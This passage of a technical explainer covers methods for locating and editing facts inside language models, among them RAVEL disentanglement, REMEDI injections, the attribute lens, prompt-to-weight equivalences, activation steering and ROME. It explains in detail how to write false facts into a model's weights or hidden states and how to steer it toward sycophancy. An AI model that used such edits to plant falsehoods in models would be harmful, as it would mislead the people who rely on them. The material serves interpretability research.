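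Hernandez and colleagues don't test whether Davis keeps his other attributes. They do find that the edit works about as often as replacing his whole representation with that of Stevens, which would presumably replace his birthplace too. The edit should do less damage, as substituting the equation for $o' - o$ into the adjusted formula shows:

$$\Delta s = W^\dagger (o' - o) = \beta W^\dagger W (s' - s) = \beta P (s' - s)$$

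Here $P$ projects onto the directions that matter for the instrument, so the edit moves Davis's representation towards Stevens's only along those directions. This leaves Davis's birthplace unchanged if it depends on other directions.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how editing one attribute can change another when both depend on the same direction. Let the hidden state at "Paris" be $(2, 1)$. The country depends on $x$, where a positive number means France and a negative one Japan. The language depends on $x + y$, where a positive number means French and a negative one Japanese. Paris starts with a country score of 2 and a language score of 3. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest change that brings the country score to $-2$, which is $(-4, 0)$. The new state is $(-2, 1)$, and its language score is $-1$, so the language has changed to Japanese as well. A method that also held the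 language score fixed could find the change $(-4, 4)$, which moves the country score just as far and leaves the language score at 3. But if the language also depended on $x$ alone, no edit could change the country without changing the language.

### Moving part of Tokyo into Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how well a method changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

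The basic operation is an interchange intervention. The model first reads a sentence about a donor, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and a program saves the hidden state at the last token of the city's name. The model then reads a question about Paris, and the program replaces part of the hidden state at "Paris" with the matching part from Tokyo:

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{Paris}} + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}})$$

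The rows of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, so $R^\top R$ is a projection like $P$. The operation is thus a representation injection whose edit direction comes from a donor. The hard part is finding an $R$ that captures the country and nothing else.

RAVEL scores each attempt in two ways. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the donor's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two. Suppose a swap meant to change only the country does so in 70% of cases, and the answer stays correct in 60% of cases for language, 50% for continent, 80% for time zone, 90% for latitude and 95% for longitude. Cause is then 70, Iso is 75, and Disentangle is 72.5.

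Making no edit would score about 48 on this scale. It would earn zero for Cause but nearly full marks for Iso, because Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues used, already answers about 95% of the questions correctly. The table gives Disentangle scores averaged over the five kinds of subject.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New subjects | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
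| Sparse autoencoder | Picks features that a classifier associates with the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | Learns directions that change the attribute when swapped | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Also learns to leave the other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. It learns only to reconstruct the state, and on new subjects it scores about the same as leaving the state unchanged. DAS (Distributed Alignment Search) learns $R$ from labelled examples of the change it should produce. Multi-task DAS adds examples of what should stay the same, and scores highest.

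The figures for cities that weren't in the training data come closest to answering the question about Paris:

| Target attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task DAS: Cause | Multi-task DAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |

Ordinary DAS usually changes the city's country, but the model then gets more than two thirds of the answers about the city's other attributes wrong. Multi-task DAS preserves most of those answers but changes the country only two times in three. The language is harder to change on its own. In Huang and colleagues' test with familiar cities and reworded questions, multi-task DAS changed it in 20.0% of cases.

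The extra training can also produce a method that changes almost nothing. For new verbs, multi-task DAS scored 90.2 on Iso but 8.8 on Cause. The Disentangle score averages the two, so it was still 49.5 even though the method rarely made the intended change.

Attributes separate gradually as the model processes the name. In the early layers, the directions learned for "country" don't work for new cities. From layer 8 the swap changes the country fairly often, and Iso rises from about 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16 of 32, where the Disentangle score peaks. This suggests a conflict between overwriting a fact and isolating it from the others. REMEDI worked best on famous subjects at layer 1 of GPT-J, where the attributes may not be separate yet. This could be one reason its edits lost so much of the subject's original description, but the models and methods differ, so confirming it would require measuring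 both effects in one model.

### Damage or correct inference?

Even multi-task DAS could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause probably lies in how Llama2-7B represents cities. However, the methods all edit a single hidden state, and this shared restriction could also be the cause.

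Whether this entanglement is a fault depends on the pair of attributes. People in a Japanese city would probably speak Japanese, so a model that changes the language along with the country is arguably right. The case is clearer for continents, because every city in Japan is in Asia. Yet RAVEL counts "Europe" as the correct continent for Paris after the swap, so a perfect score would require the model to place Paris in both Japan and Europe. Many time zone labels also begin with the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so changing a city's continent but not its time zone would leave a contradiction. Huang and colleagues recognise that country entails continent, and call the changes that spread between entangled attributes "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

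A city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude, and Huang and colleagues list the two as the least correlated of the attribute pairs they discuss. If changing one also changes the other, the swap has copied something it shouldn't have.

The same could be true of country and language. The hidden state at "Tokyo" contains information about both Japan and Japanese. If the two share directions, the swap copies the language along with the country, and the result looks as if the model had inferred the language from the country. A donor whose language is unusual for its country, such as Montreal, could distinguish the two explanations. If the swap moves only Montreal's country into Tokyo and the model infers the language from "Canada", it will probably answer "English". If the swap copies the language too, the model will answer "French". RAVEL's scores don't separate these cases.

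RAVEL's strictness suits its purpose, which is to compare methods for locating an attribute inside a network. Someone who edits a model in order to use it will usually want the continent to change with the country. A prompt can state an exception, such as that Paris is in Japan but its people still speak French, while a swap has no comparable way to do so. Huang and colleagues include neither prompts nor weight edits in their comparison, so it doesn't show how often a model would respect such a sentence.

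### Newer models and sparse autoencoders

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated part of the test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, using a city's continent, country and language. Half of their questions ask about the attribute that should change and half about one that shouldn't, so doing nothing would again score about 50. These are the scores at the best layer for each method:

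| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected entries of the hidden state | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole hidden state | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

DAS scores highest on every attribute. It trains directly on the score here, so it also learns to leave the other attributes alone. The autoencoder's features are generally no better than single entries of the hidden state used directly. Mueller and colleagues tried editing both the subject representation and the last token of the prompt and kept whichever position worked better, so not all of these edits are to the subject representation.

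With DAS, country has the lowest score in both models. This may be because some of the supposed errors are correct inferences. A new country implies a new continent and often a new language, while a new continent doesn't determine the country. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

Sparse autoencoders have done better in some later tests. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for them, includes a version of RAVEL that trains a mask to choose which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports a score of 0.62 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for an autoencoder that uses more features for more complex text. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an autoencoder at the same layer, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso. Both autoencoders do clearly better than doing nothing, unlike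 the one Huang and colleagues tested. Part of the improvement may come from the trained mask, which uses labelled examples to select features.

Better autoencoders don't always separate attributes better. *C²R* (2026) made it less common for one concept to split across several features or for one feature to absorb part of another, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same. Researchers who want to isolate an attribute still use multi-task DAS. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies it to the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, with five times as many training pairs about language as about the other attributes. The ratio affects the balance between making the change successfully and avoiding side effects.

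### Predicting which relations are linear

Before trying to invert a linear map, it helps to know whether one exists. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found the same wide range of results in OLMo-3-7B as the original paper did in GPT-J. The map matched the model for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers suspected the difference depends on how prominent the answer already is in the subject representation.

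The test used the neutral prompt "[name] is known for". It subtracted the hidden state of another subject of the same type from the subject's own, multiplied the difference by the Jacobian at that other subject, and averaged the results over several such subjects. It then applied the model's output step to the average and recorded how highly the model's answer for a relation, such as the name of a person's father, ranked. Although the ranking is produced without any information about the relation, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness across 28 relations. The correlation was lower in six other models, from 0.43 to 0.69. In Qwen3 8B, applying the output step directly to the subject representation gave a higher correlation, 0.79 against 0.66.

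The score predicts which relations are linear much better than it predicts which subjects will fit the map. Within a relation, the median correlation was only 0.235. Rohweder and colleagues attribute some of this to ambiguous names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top-ranked token was the beginning of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen works on whistleblowing. Scoring only the first token is also a problem, because the model's answer for 54 of 91 people's universities was just "University", which doesn't identify one.

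Another experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests that editing a country's capital by inverting an LRE would probably change its largest city as well, although they didn't try the edit. An LRE adds a part that depends on the subject, $\beta W s$, to a constant that depends only on the relation. The LRE for capitals gave the right capital for 12 of 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. It still got 12 right when its subject part was replaced with the one from the LRE for largest cities. Evidently the two LREs extract much the same information about a country, and the constant determines which city comes out. The change in largest city wouldn't follow from the new capital, because a country can move its capital without changing which of its cities is largest.

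## What a prompt changes inside the model, and what an injection changes

Hernandez and colleagues also used their linear maps to examine GPT-J's hidden states while it processed misleading prompts. If a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then begins the same sentence a third time, GPT-J will almost certainly complete it with "Oslo". The prompt may have replaced London with Oslo in the hidden state at "England", or it may have left London there and changed the answer in some other way. An injection at "England" alters that hidden state directly, so its internal effect resembles the prompt's only if the prompt alters that state too.

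### The stored fact under a misleading prompt

The tool for this is the attribute lens. The linear map for capitals approximates how the upper layers get from a country's hidden state to its capital. The lens applies that map to a hidden state $h$, then uses the model's own output step, $D$, to turn the result into word probabilities:

$$D(\text{LRE}(h))$$

The choice of map determines which attribute the lens shows. For example, Bill Bradley was an American senator who played basketball and studied at Princeton. When the model processes the text "Bill Bradley was a", one map gives predictions about his sport and another gives predictions about his university, both from the same hidden states.

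Hernandez and colleagues built 11,891 prompts that state a falsehood twice, like the one about Oslo, and another 11,891 that state it once and add the instruction "Repeat exactly". GPT-J recalled all these facts correctly without the distraction. The researchers applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which in the example is the third "England". The table shows how often the true value ranked first, in the top two or in the top three.

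| Prompt | Source of the ranking | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice | Lens at the subject | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly" | Lens at the subject | 63% | 73% | 78% |

GPT-J almost never outputs the truth, but the lens's top prediction is correct more than half the time. The third "England" comes after both mentions of Oslo and could draw on them through attention, yet the lens still decodes London from its hidden state in most cases. This suggests that a prompt can determine the output while the stored fact remains in the subject representation. At the final "is", the model can attend to an earlier "Oslo" and copy it without using "England".

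The 54% rate is only slightly below the linear maps' average on ordinary prompts, where they matched GPT-J's answer 59% of the time. That average covers a different mix of facts, and Hernandez and colleagues give no figure for the same facts without the distraction, but the false statements don't seem to have made the lens much worse.

These prompts make copying unusually easy, because the third sentence repeats the first two word for word. A model can follow "Repeat exactly" without representing Oslo as England's capital. A long passage about the English parliament moving to Oslo might change the hidden state at "England" much more. The table also doesn't show how often the lens found the false value, so some of these hidden states may have contained both cities.

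The lens can't independently check an injection made by running the same map backwards, because that method finds a vector that makes the map, and therefore the lens, output "Oslo". The lens would be a fairer test of REMEDI, which doesn't use the map, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't use it for that.

### REMEDI's edit directions as a probe

The REMEDI paper has its own way of reading a subject representation. Hernandez and colleagues reasoned that if adding a certain vector makes GPT-J treat England's capital as Oslo, a hidden state that already encodes Oslo should point in a similar direction. They take the edit direction for an attribute, $d_{\text{attr}}$, and compute its dot product with the subject representation. They then do the same for a competing attribute, the distractor, and predict an error if

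$$h_{\text{entity}}^\top d_{\text{dist}} > h_{\text{entity}}^\top d_{\text{attr}}$$

To predict errors in prior knowledge, the test uses a prompt with no false statements. London is the attribute and Oslo the distractor, and the test predicts a wrong answer if "England" aligns better with Oslo. To predict contextual errors, the test uses a prompt that says England's capital is Oslo, so Oslo becomes the attribute and London the distractor. The test then predicts that GPT-J will ignore the prompt if "England" still aligns better with London.

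Suppose the hidden state at "England" is $(2, 1)$, the direction for London is $(1, 1)$ and the direction for Oslo is $(1, -1)$. The dot products are 3 for London and 1 for Oslo, so the test correctly predicts that GPT-J will prefer London when the prompt contains no false statement. If a false statement naming Oslo is added to the prompt and the hidden state doesn't change, the test still predicts London. But the lens experiment suggests that GPT-J can copy "Oslo" from the prompt while the state at "England" still encodes London. In such cases, the test's prediction would be a false alarm.

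Hernandez and colleagues score the predictions with two measures. Treating an error by GPT-J as a positive case, let TP and TN be the numbers of correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN the numbers of incorrect ones. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Both equal 1 for perfect predictions. Random guessing gives a $\phi$ of about 0, but its $F_1$ depends on how common errors are.

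| Method | Prior: $F_1$ | Prior: $\phi$ | Contextual: $F_1$ | Contextual: $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed attribute vectors | .34 | .17 | .34 | .08 |
| Fact probe | .33 | .21 | .38 | .18 |
| Shortcut probe | .53 | .43 | .40 | .21 |
| REMEDI | .39 | .26 | .42 | .24 |
| Control: model with random weights | .54 | .09 | .51 | .04 |
| Skyline: trained on labelled errors | .94 | .93 | .94 | .93 |

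The fact probe learns to predict true facts from hidden states, while the shortcut probe learns to predict the model's own preferred answers. For the control, Hernandez and colleagues trained a REMEDI editor on a GPT-J with random weights, which has learned no facts. The skyline, used as an upper bound, is a classifier trained on examples of GPT-J's successes and failures.

The control has a higher $F_1$ than REMEDI, but probably only because a random model is wrong more often. GPT-J ranked the false value above the true one in 816 of 5,000 records, so always predicting an error would give an $F_1$ of .28 on prior knowledge. A random model should be wrong about half the time, so flipping a coin would give about .50. The $\phi$ values are therefore more useful, and REMEDI's is higher than both chance and the control's.

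REMEDI predicts contextual errors better than the other probes, though its lead over the shortcut probe is small. Its predictions account for about 6% of the variance in these errors ($.24^2 \approx .06$), compared with 86% for the skyline. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not very accurate. It also requires the user to know both the right attribute and a plausible wrong one in advance.

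#### Do prompts and injections use the same code?

Hernandez and colleagues trained the editor without stating the facts in the prompts, so they count its success at correcting contextual errors as further evidence that GPT-J represents prompted and learned facts in a shared form. If so, a prompt about Oslo and an injection of Oslo would add similar information to the subject representation.

The evidence for this is weak, because the probe could predict contextual errors without detecting anything from the prompt. A strong link between "England" and London makes a prompt more likely to fail, and it also raises the dot product with London's direction regardless of the prompt. The paper has no control that probes the same subjects without the false statement. If the predictions were just as good in that control, the probe would be measuring only the strength of the old fact.

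The test's design also complicates the conclusion. A dot product depends on both length and direction, so a long edit direction can score higher than a better-aligned short one. The directions also come from an editor trained for layer 1, but Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for the subject representation separately and got slightly better results from later layers.

The result is also weaker in the other two models, where $\phi$ for contextual errors is .01 (GPT2-XL) and .07 (Llama-2-13b). Hernandez and colleagues write that REMEDI transfers effectively to contextual errors in all three models, but values this close to zero don't support that.

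### Replacing an added token with an altered one

Even if a prompt leaves "England" unchanged, an injection there might have the same effect on later tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that it can, under restrictive conditions. Their proof concerns a single attention head. The token that is gathering information has a query $q = W_Q h$, and each token $j$ available to it has a key $k_j = W_K h_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V h_j$. The head's output is a weighted average of the values:

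$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The theorem requires a vector $z$ that doesn't affect values ($W_V z = 0$) but does affect the attention weight ($q^\top W_K z \neq 0$). If such a $z$ exists, adding some vector $r$ to the hidden state at "England" gives exactly the same head output as adding the token "Oslo" to the prompt.

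The proof constructs $r$ by making one token do the work of two. Suppose that the weights $a_j$ are 1 for "England" and 3 for "Oslo". Together the tokens have a weight of 4, and their average value is a quarter England's and three quarters Oslo's. The altered "England" needs that same value and that same weight. Moving its hidden state three quarters of the way towards Oslo's produces the right value, since $W_V$ is linear. The move also changes the weight, though usually not to 4, so a multiple of $z$ corrects the weight without affecting the value:

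$$r = \tfrac{3}{4}\,(h_{\text{Oslo}} - h_{\text{England}}) + c\,z$$

In general, the fraction is $a_{\text{Oslo}} / (a_{\text{England}} + a_{\text{Oslo}})$. $W_V$ maps many vectors to zero because a head's values have far fewer entries than a hidden state.

The theorem is compatible with the lens results because it concerns what a later token receives, not the hidden state at "England". With the prompt, the head gets the information about Oslo from a separate token, so the hidden state at "England" can still encode London. With the injection, that state contains the information about Oslo. The lens could therefore produce different results at "England" even when the head's output is identical.

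#### Limits of the match

The theorem covers only one layer and holds all the other hidden states fixed. A change at one layer alters the queries, keys and values at the next, so a match at one layer doesn't guarantee a match at the output. The heads in a layer use different matrices, and there may be no single $r$ that satisfies all of them. The proof also leaves out the encoding of word order and the rescaling of hidden states. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that prompting and steering are equivalent in a whole model.

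The right $r$ also depends on the query. A question about England's capital and one about its food produce different queries, which give "Oslo" different weights. A vector built for the first question still matches the prompt exactly on the second if the change in the query is perpendicular to both $W_K(h_{\text{Oslo}} - h_{\text{England}})$ and $W_K r$. Otherwise, the difference between the two outputs is at most

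$$\frac{D\,\big(2\,\|k_{\text{Oslo}} - k_{\text{England}}\| + \|W_K r\|\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query known to give an exact match, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two tokens' values. The bound grows in proportion to $\rho$, but the error can never exceed $D$.

Longer prompts are harder to match because each added token can introduce another direction along which the query must not change. If each word is one token, stating "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice adds fourteen tokens and creates up to fifteen such directions instead of two.

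Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's actual attention computation, including word order and rescaling. The error was very small for queries in the matching set and grew with distance from that set. Adding more prompt tokens, or altering more existing ones, generally increased the error.

Zhu and Zhu also compared the vector that best reproduced a safety prompt with an ordinary steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states for two sets of texts. They call the two highly correlated in the main text but describe only partial alignment in the appendix. The theorem shows that a suitable vector can exist, but not that common methods find it. They didn't test REMEDI.

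### A prompt as a temporary weight change

A similar equivalence connects prompts to weight edits. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that removing a prompt and changing one MLP matrix can give the same result as keeping the prompt. Let $C$ be the two false statements about Oslo and $x$ the final "is". The attention output at $x$ is $A(C, x)$ with the statements and $A(x)$ without them. If $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, the required change is

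$$\Delta_x W = \frac{W\,\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta_x W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, because $A(x)^\top A(x) = \|A(x)\|^2$. Adding this to the original $W A(x)$ gives $W A(C,x)$, which is what the matrix would have produced with the prompt. The change has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It is also the smallest change that produces this output, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and it has no effect on inputs perpendicular to $A(x)$.

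The change is different for every query because both $A(x)$ and the prompt's effect on it depend on $x$. An invented example shows what goes wrong if one reuses it. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, and suppose the prompt changes the attention output at "is" from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta_x W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 1)$, as required. Now take a token in a question about English food, where the attention output is $(1, 1)$ with or without the prompt. The correct change for this token is zero, but the reused matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 1.5)$. A fixed weight change can thus affect questions that the prompt would have left alone.

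Most transformers also add the attention output directly to the hidden state, bypassing the MLP. Reproducing the prompt's effect exactly then requires a vector as well as a matrix. Dherin and colleagues compare the vector to steering vectors and the matrix to the rank-one updates of weight editors such as ROME. They suggest that all these techniques act on the mechanism by which a model adapts to its prompt.

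The formula is weak evidence that prompts and ROME store facts alike, because a rank-one change can always move the output for a single nonzero input to any chosen value. The result holds even for a network with random weights, and for one that uses a recurrent layer in place of attention. Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes $\Delta_x W$. Their main experiments use small transformers trained on linear regression. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with the prompt and with the equivalent weight change agreed to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra but doesn't test factual knowledge.

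#### One fixed change for every query

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single change that approximates a prompt's effect for all queries. They averaged the vectors over a set of examples and fitted one matrix by least squares. The table shows accuracy for Gemma 3 1B with the original prompt, and with the fixed change but no prompt.

| Task | With the prompt | With the fixed change |
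|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recall 4 invented pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Recall 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The first three tasks test whether the change can replace an instruction, since the model already has the knowledge it needs. The invented pairs are closer to a new fact about England. The change stored them well, but recall dropped considerably when a question was worded differently from the text used to compute the change. The prompt contains the pairs as text, so the model can attend to them directly when it answers any new question.

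### How steering compares with prompting

These equivalences don't show which method works better in practice. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares prompting with activation steering on Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each. A judge model rates each response from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the question. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report these scores alongside those of their own method, PSR (Prompt Steering Replacement):

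| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR in all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting easily beats the simple steering methods. HyperSteer does about as well as prompting. It is the method in the table most similar to REMEDI, because it uses a trained network to turn a written instruction into an intervention. But AxBench tests whether a concept appears in the response, not whether the model assigns a new attribute to a particular subject. A response about England could score well for the concept by mentioning Oslo repeatedly, without treating Oslo as England's capital. The benchmark also has no equivalent of the neighbourhood score, such as a check that the model still gives Oslo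 as Norway's capital.

Heyman and Vandeputte investigated why simple steering works less well than prompting. They had a model write a response under a prompt, ran the same response through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first. The difference at each token is the vector that steering would have to add there to reproduce the prompt's effect. For a prompt that made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic, this difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas most steering methods add the same amount at every token.

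PSR instead calculates the strength at each token from that token's hidden state. Heyman and Vandeputte trained it to reproduce the prompt's effect on hidden states. On AxBench, PSR was trained on 72 examples per concept, while the prompt involved no such training, so the comparison again partly measures the value of examples. In the 2B model, PSR scored higher, but relevance dropped noticeably.

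One experiment on personality traits such as sycophancy compared methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. Prompting scored 91.5 for trait expression in Llama 3.2 3B, 95.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 71.6 in Qwen2.5 7B. PSR in all layers scored slightly higher in the two Llama models (92.5 and 96.4) and clearly higher in Qwen (83.9). A difference-of-means vector added at one layer scored only 29 to 35.

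Steering can score well without reproducing the prompt's internal effects. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering a single layer left that layer's hidden states further from their prompted values than they were without steering. The gap narrowed in later layers. Cai and colleagues saw no such recovery with REMEDI in the last five layers of GPT2-XL, but they measured predictions about facts, while the Llama experiment measured hidden states during a sycophantic response.

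#### Instructions with specific content

Instructions about format are somewhat closer to facts, because some of them contain a specific value. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" call for different responses, just as moving England's capital to Oslo and moving it to Madrid are different edits. Heyman and Vandeputte tested twelve types of format instruction, and five of them need such a value, which a single vector for "sections" can't supply. The version of PSR trained directly on responses beat prompting in one of four models across all twelve types, and in three of the four when those five types were excluded. REMEDI partly avoids this problem by computing a new vector from each sentence.

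Combining the methods worked better than prompting alone. Gemma 2 9B followed the format instructions 85.7% of the time with prompting alone and 93.1% with single-layer PSR added. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. Combining REMEDI with a prompt had a similar benefit for occupations in GPT-J.

Zhu and Zhu also compared behaviour, using four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or for a few tokens starting there. It often had most of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to accuracy on other tasks. In one example, the altered model began its response with "Sorry" and went on to refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The experiments don't show whether the effect persisted through the altered hidden state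 or through the word "Sorry" itself.

Prompting did well at making responses positive or polite, and at getting models to put a mathematical answer in a box. Steering was better than prompting at getting them to write the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box such answers anyway, so a plain-text instruction has to override that tendency. Prompts also often failed to override a prior association in the CounterFact results. But Zhu and Zhu chose the steering layer and strength using 50 held-out problems and used a single fixed sentence as the prompt, so better wording might have narrowed the gap.

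## Writing the new fact into the weights

The rank-one matrix that reproduces a prompt's effect is different for every query, so it can't be reused. ROME instead computes a single rank-one change for one fact and leaves it in the model. In one example, Meng and colleagues change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. They first choose a place in the network, then find a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when inserted there, and finally change a matrix so that it outputs this vector whenever the Space Needle is mentioned.

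### Causal tracing

To choose the place, Meng and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and a program saves every hidden state.
2. In the second run, the program adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses track of the subject and will probably get the city wrong.
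3. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its saved value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the answer depends on information in that state.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. ROME therefore edits an MLP in the middle layers.

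### An injection that becomes a weight change

The MLP's second matrix, $W$, turns an input vector $k$ (the key) into an output vector $v = Wk$ (the value). This $W$ is part of the model, unlike the one that REMEDI learns. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which the key identifies the subject and the value holds what the model associates with that subject.

To get the key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, ROME puts 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens in front of the name and averages the keys at the name's last token. The averaging removes much of the influence of the surrounding text, so $k_*$ mostly represents the name.

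The new value, $v_*$, comes from an optimisation. A program replaces the MLP's output at "Needle" with a trial vector $z$, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(\text{Paris} \mid x_j + q,\, z) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q',\, z)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid q')\big)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt about the tower's location, the $x_j$ are $N$ random texts placed before it, and $q'$ is "The Space Needle is a". The first term makes "Paris" likely. The KL term keeps the model's general description of the tower close to the original.

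This step injects the edit direction $v_* - Wk_*$ into the subject's representation. ROME optimises a new vector for each fact instead of learning to make vectors from sentences, so it needs no training records.

The last step makes the injection permanent by replacing $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and the matrix $C = KK^\top$ records which directions are common among them. $\Lambda$ is the edit direction divided by a number chosen so that $\hat{W}$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$: $\hat{W}k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$. Of all the matrices that do this, $\hat{W}$ changes the outputs for the sampled keys the least, measured by squared error.

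### How a neighbour receives part of the change

The new matrix also acts on every other key. For a key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = g(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad g(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every subject therefore receives the same edit direction, multiplied by $g(k)$, which measures how much the subject's key overlaps with the Space Needle's. For the Space Needle itself, $g$ is 1.

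Here is an invented example. Suppose that keys have two entries, one for a feature that Seattle landmarks share and one for a feature that only the Space Needle has. The Space Needle's key is $(2, 1)$ and Pike Place Market's is $(2, 0)$. The two entries of the output are scores for Seattle and Paris, and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives $(4, 0)$ for both landmarks. The edit should give the Space Needle $(0, 4)$, so the edit direction is $(-4, 4)$.

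If $C$ were the identity matrix, $g$ for the market would be $4/5$. Its output would become $(4, 0) + 0.8 \times (-4, 4) = (0.8, 3.2)$, and the market would move to Paris too. But the shared feature is common in ordinary text, so suppose that $C$ has 12 and 1 on its diagonal. Then $g$ falls to $1/4$ and the new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -3 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle gets $(0, 4)$ as intended, while the market gets $(3, 1)$. The market stays in Seattle, but its lead over Paris has shrunk from 4 to 2. A neighbour with the same overlap and an initial lead of less than 2 would have switched to Paris.

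This kind of overlap explains why ROME causes a net drop of about four points in GPT-J's neighbourhood score. Most of the 21% that Hernandez and colleagues report probably comes from errors the unedited model already makes.

*SUIT* reduces the leak by changing the key. It computes keys for 10,000 subjects, finds the few directions that account for most of their combined squared length, and removes those directions from the key before calculating the update. In the example, this would remove the shared feature and leave $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with the market's key. The paper reports that this method preserves other facts much better than earlier editors do in Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5.

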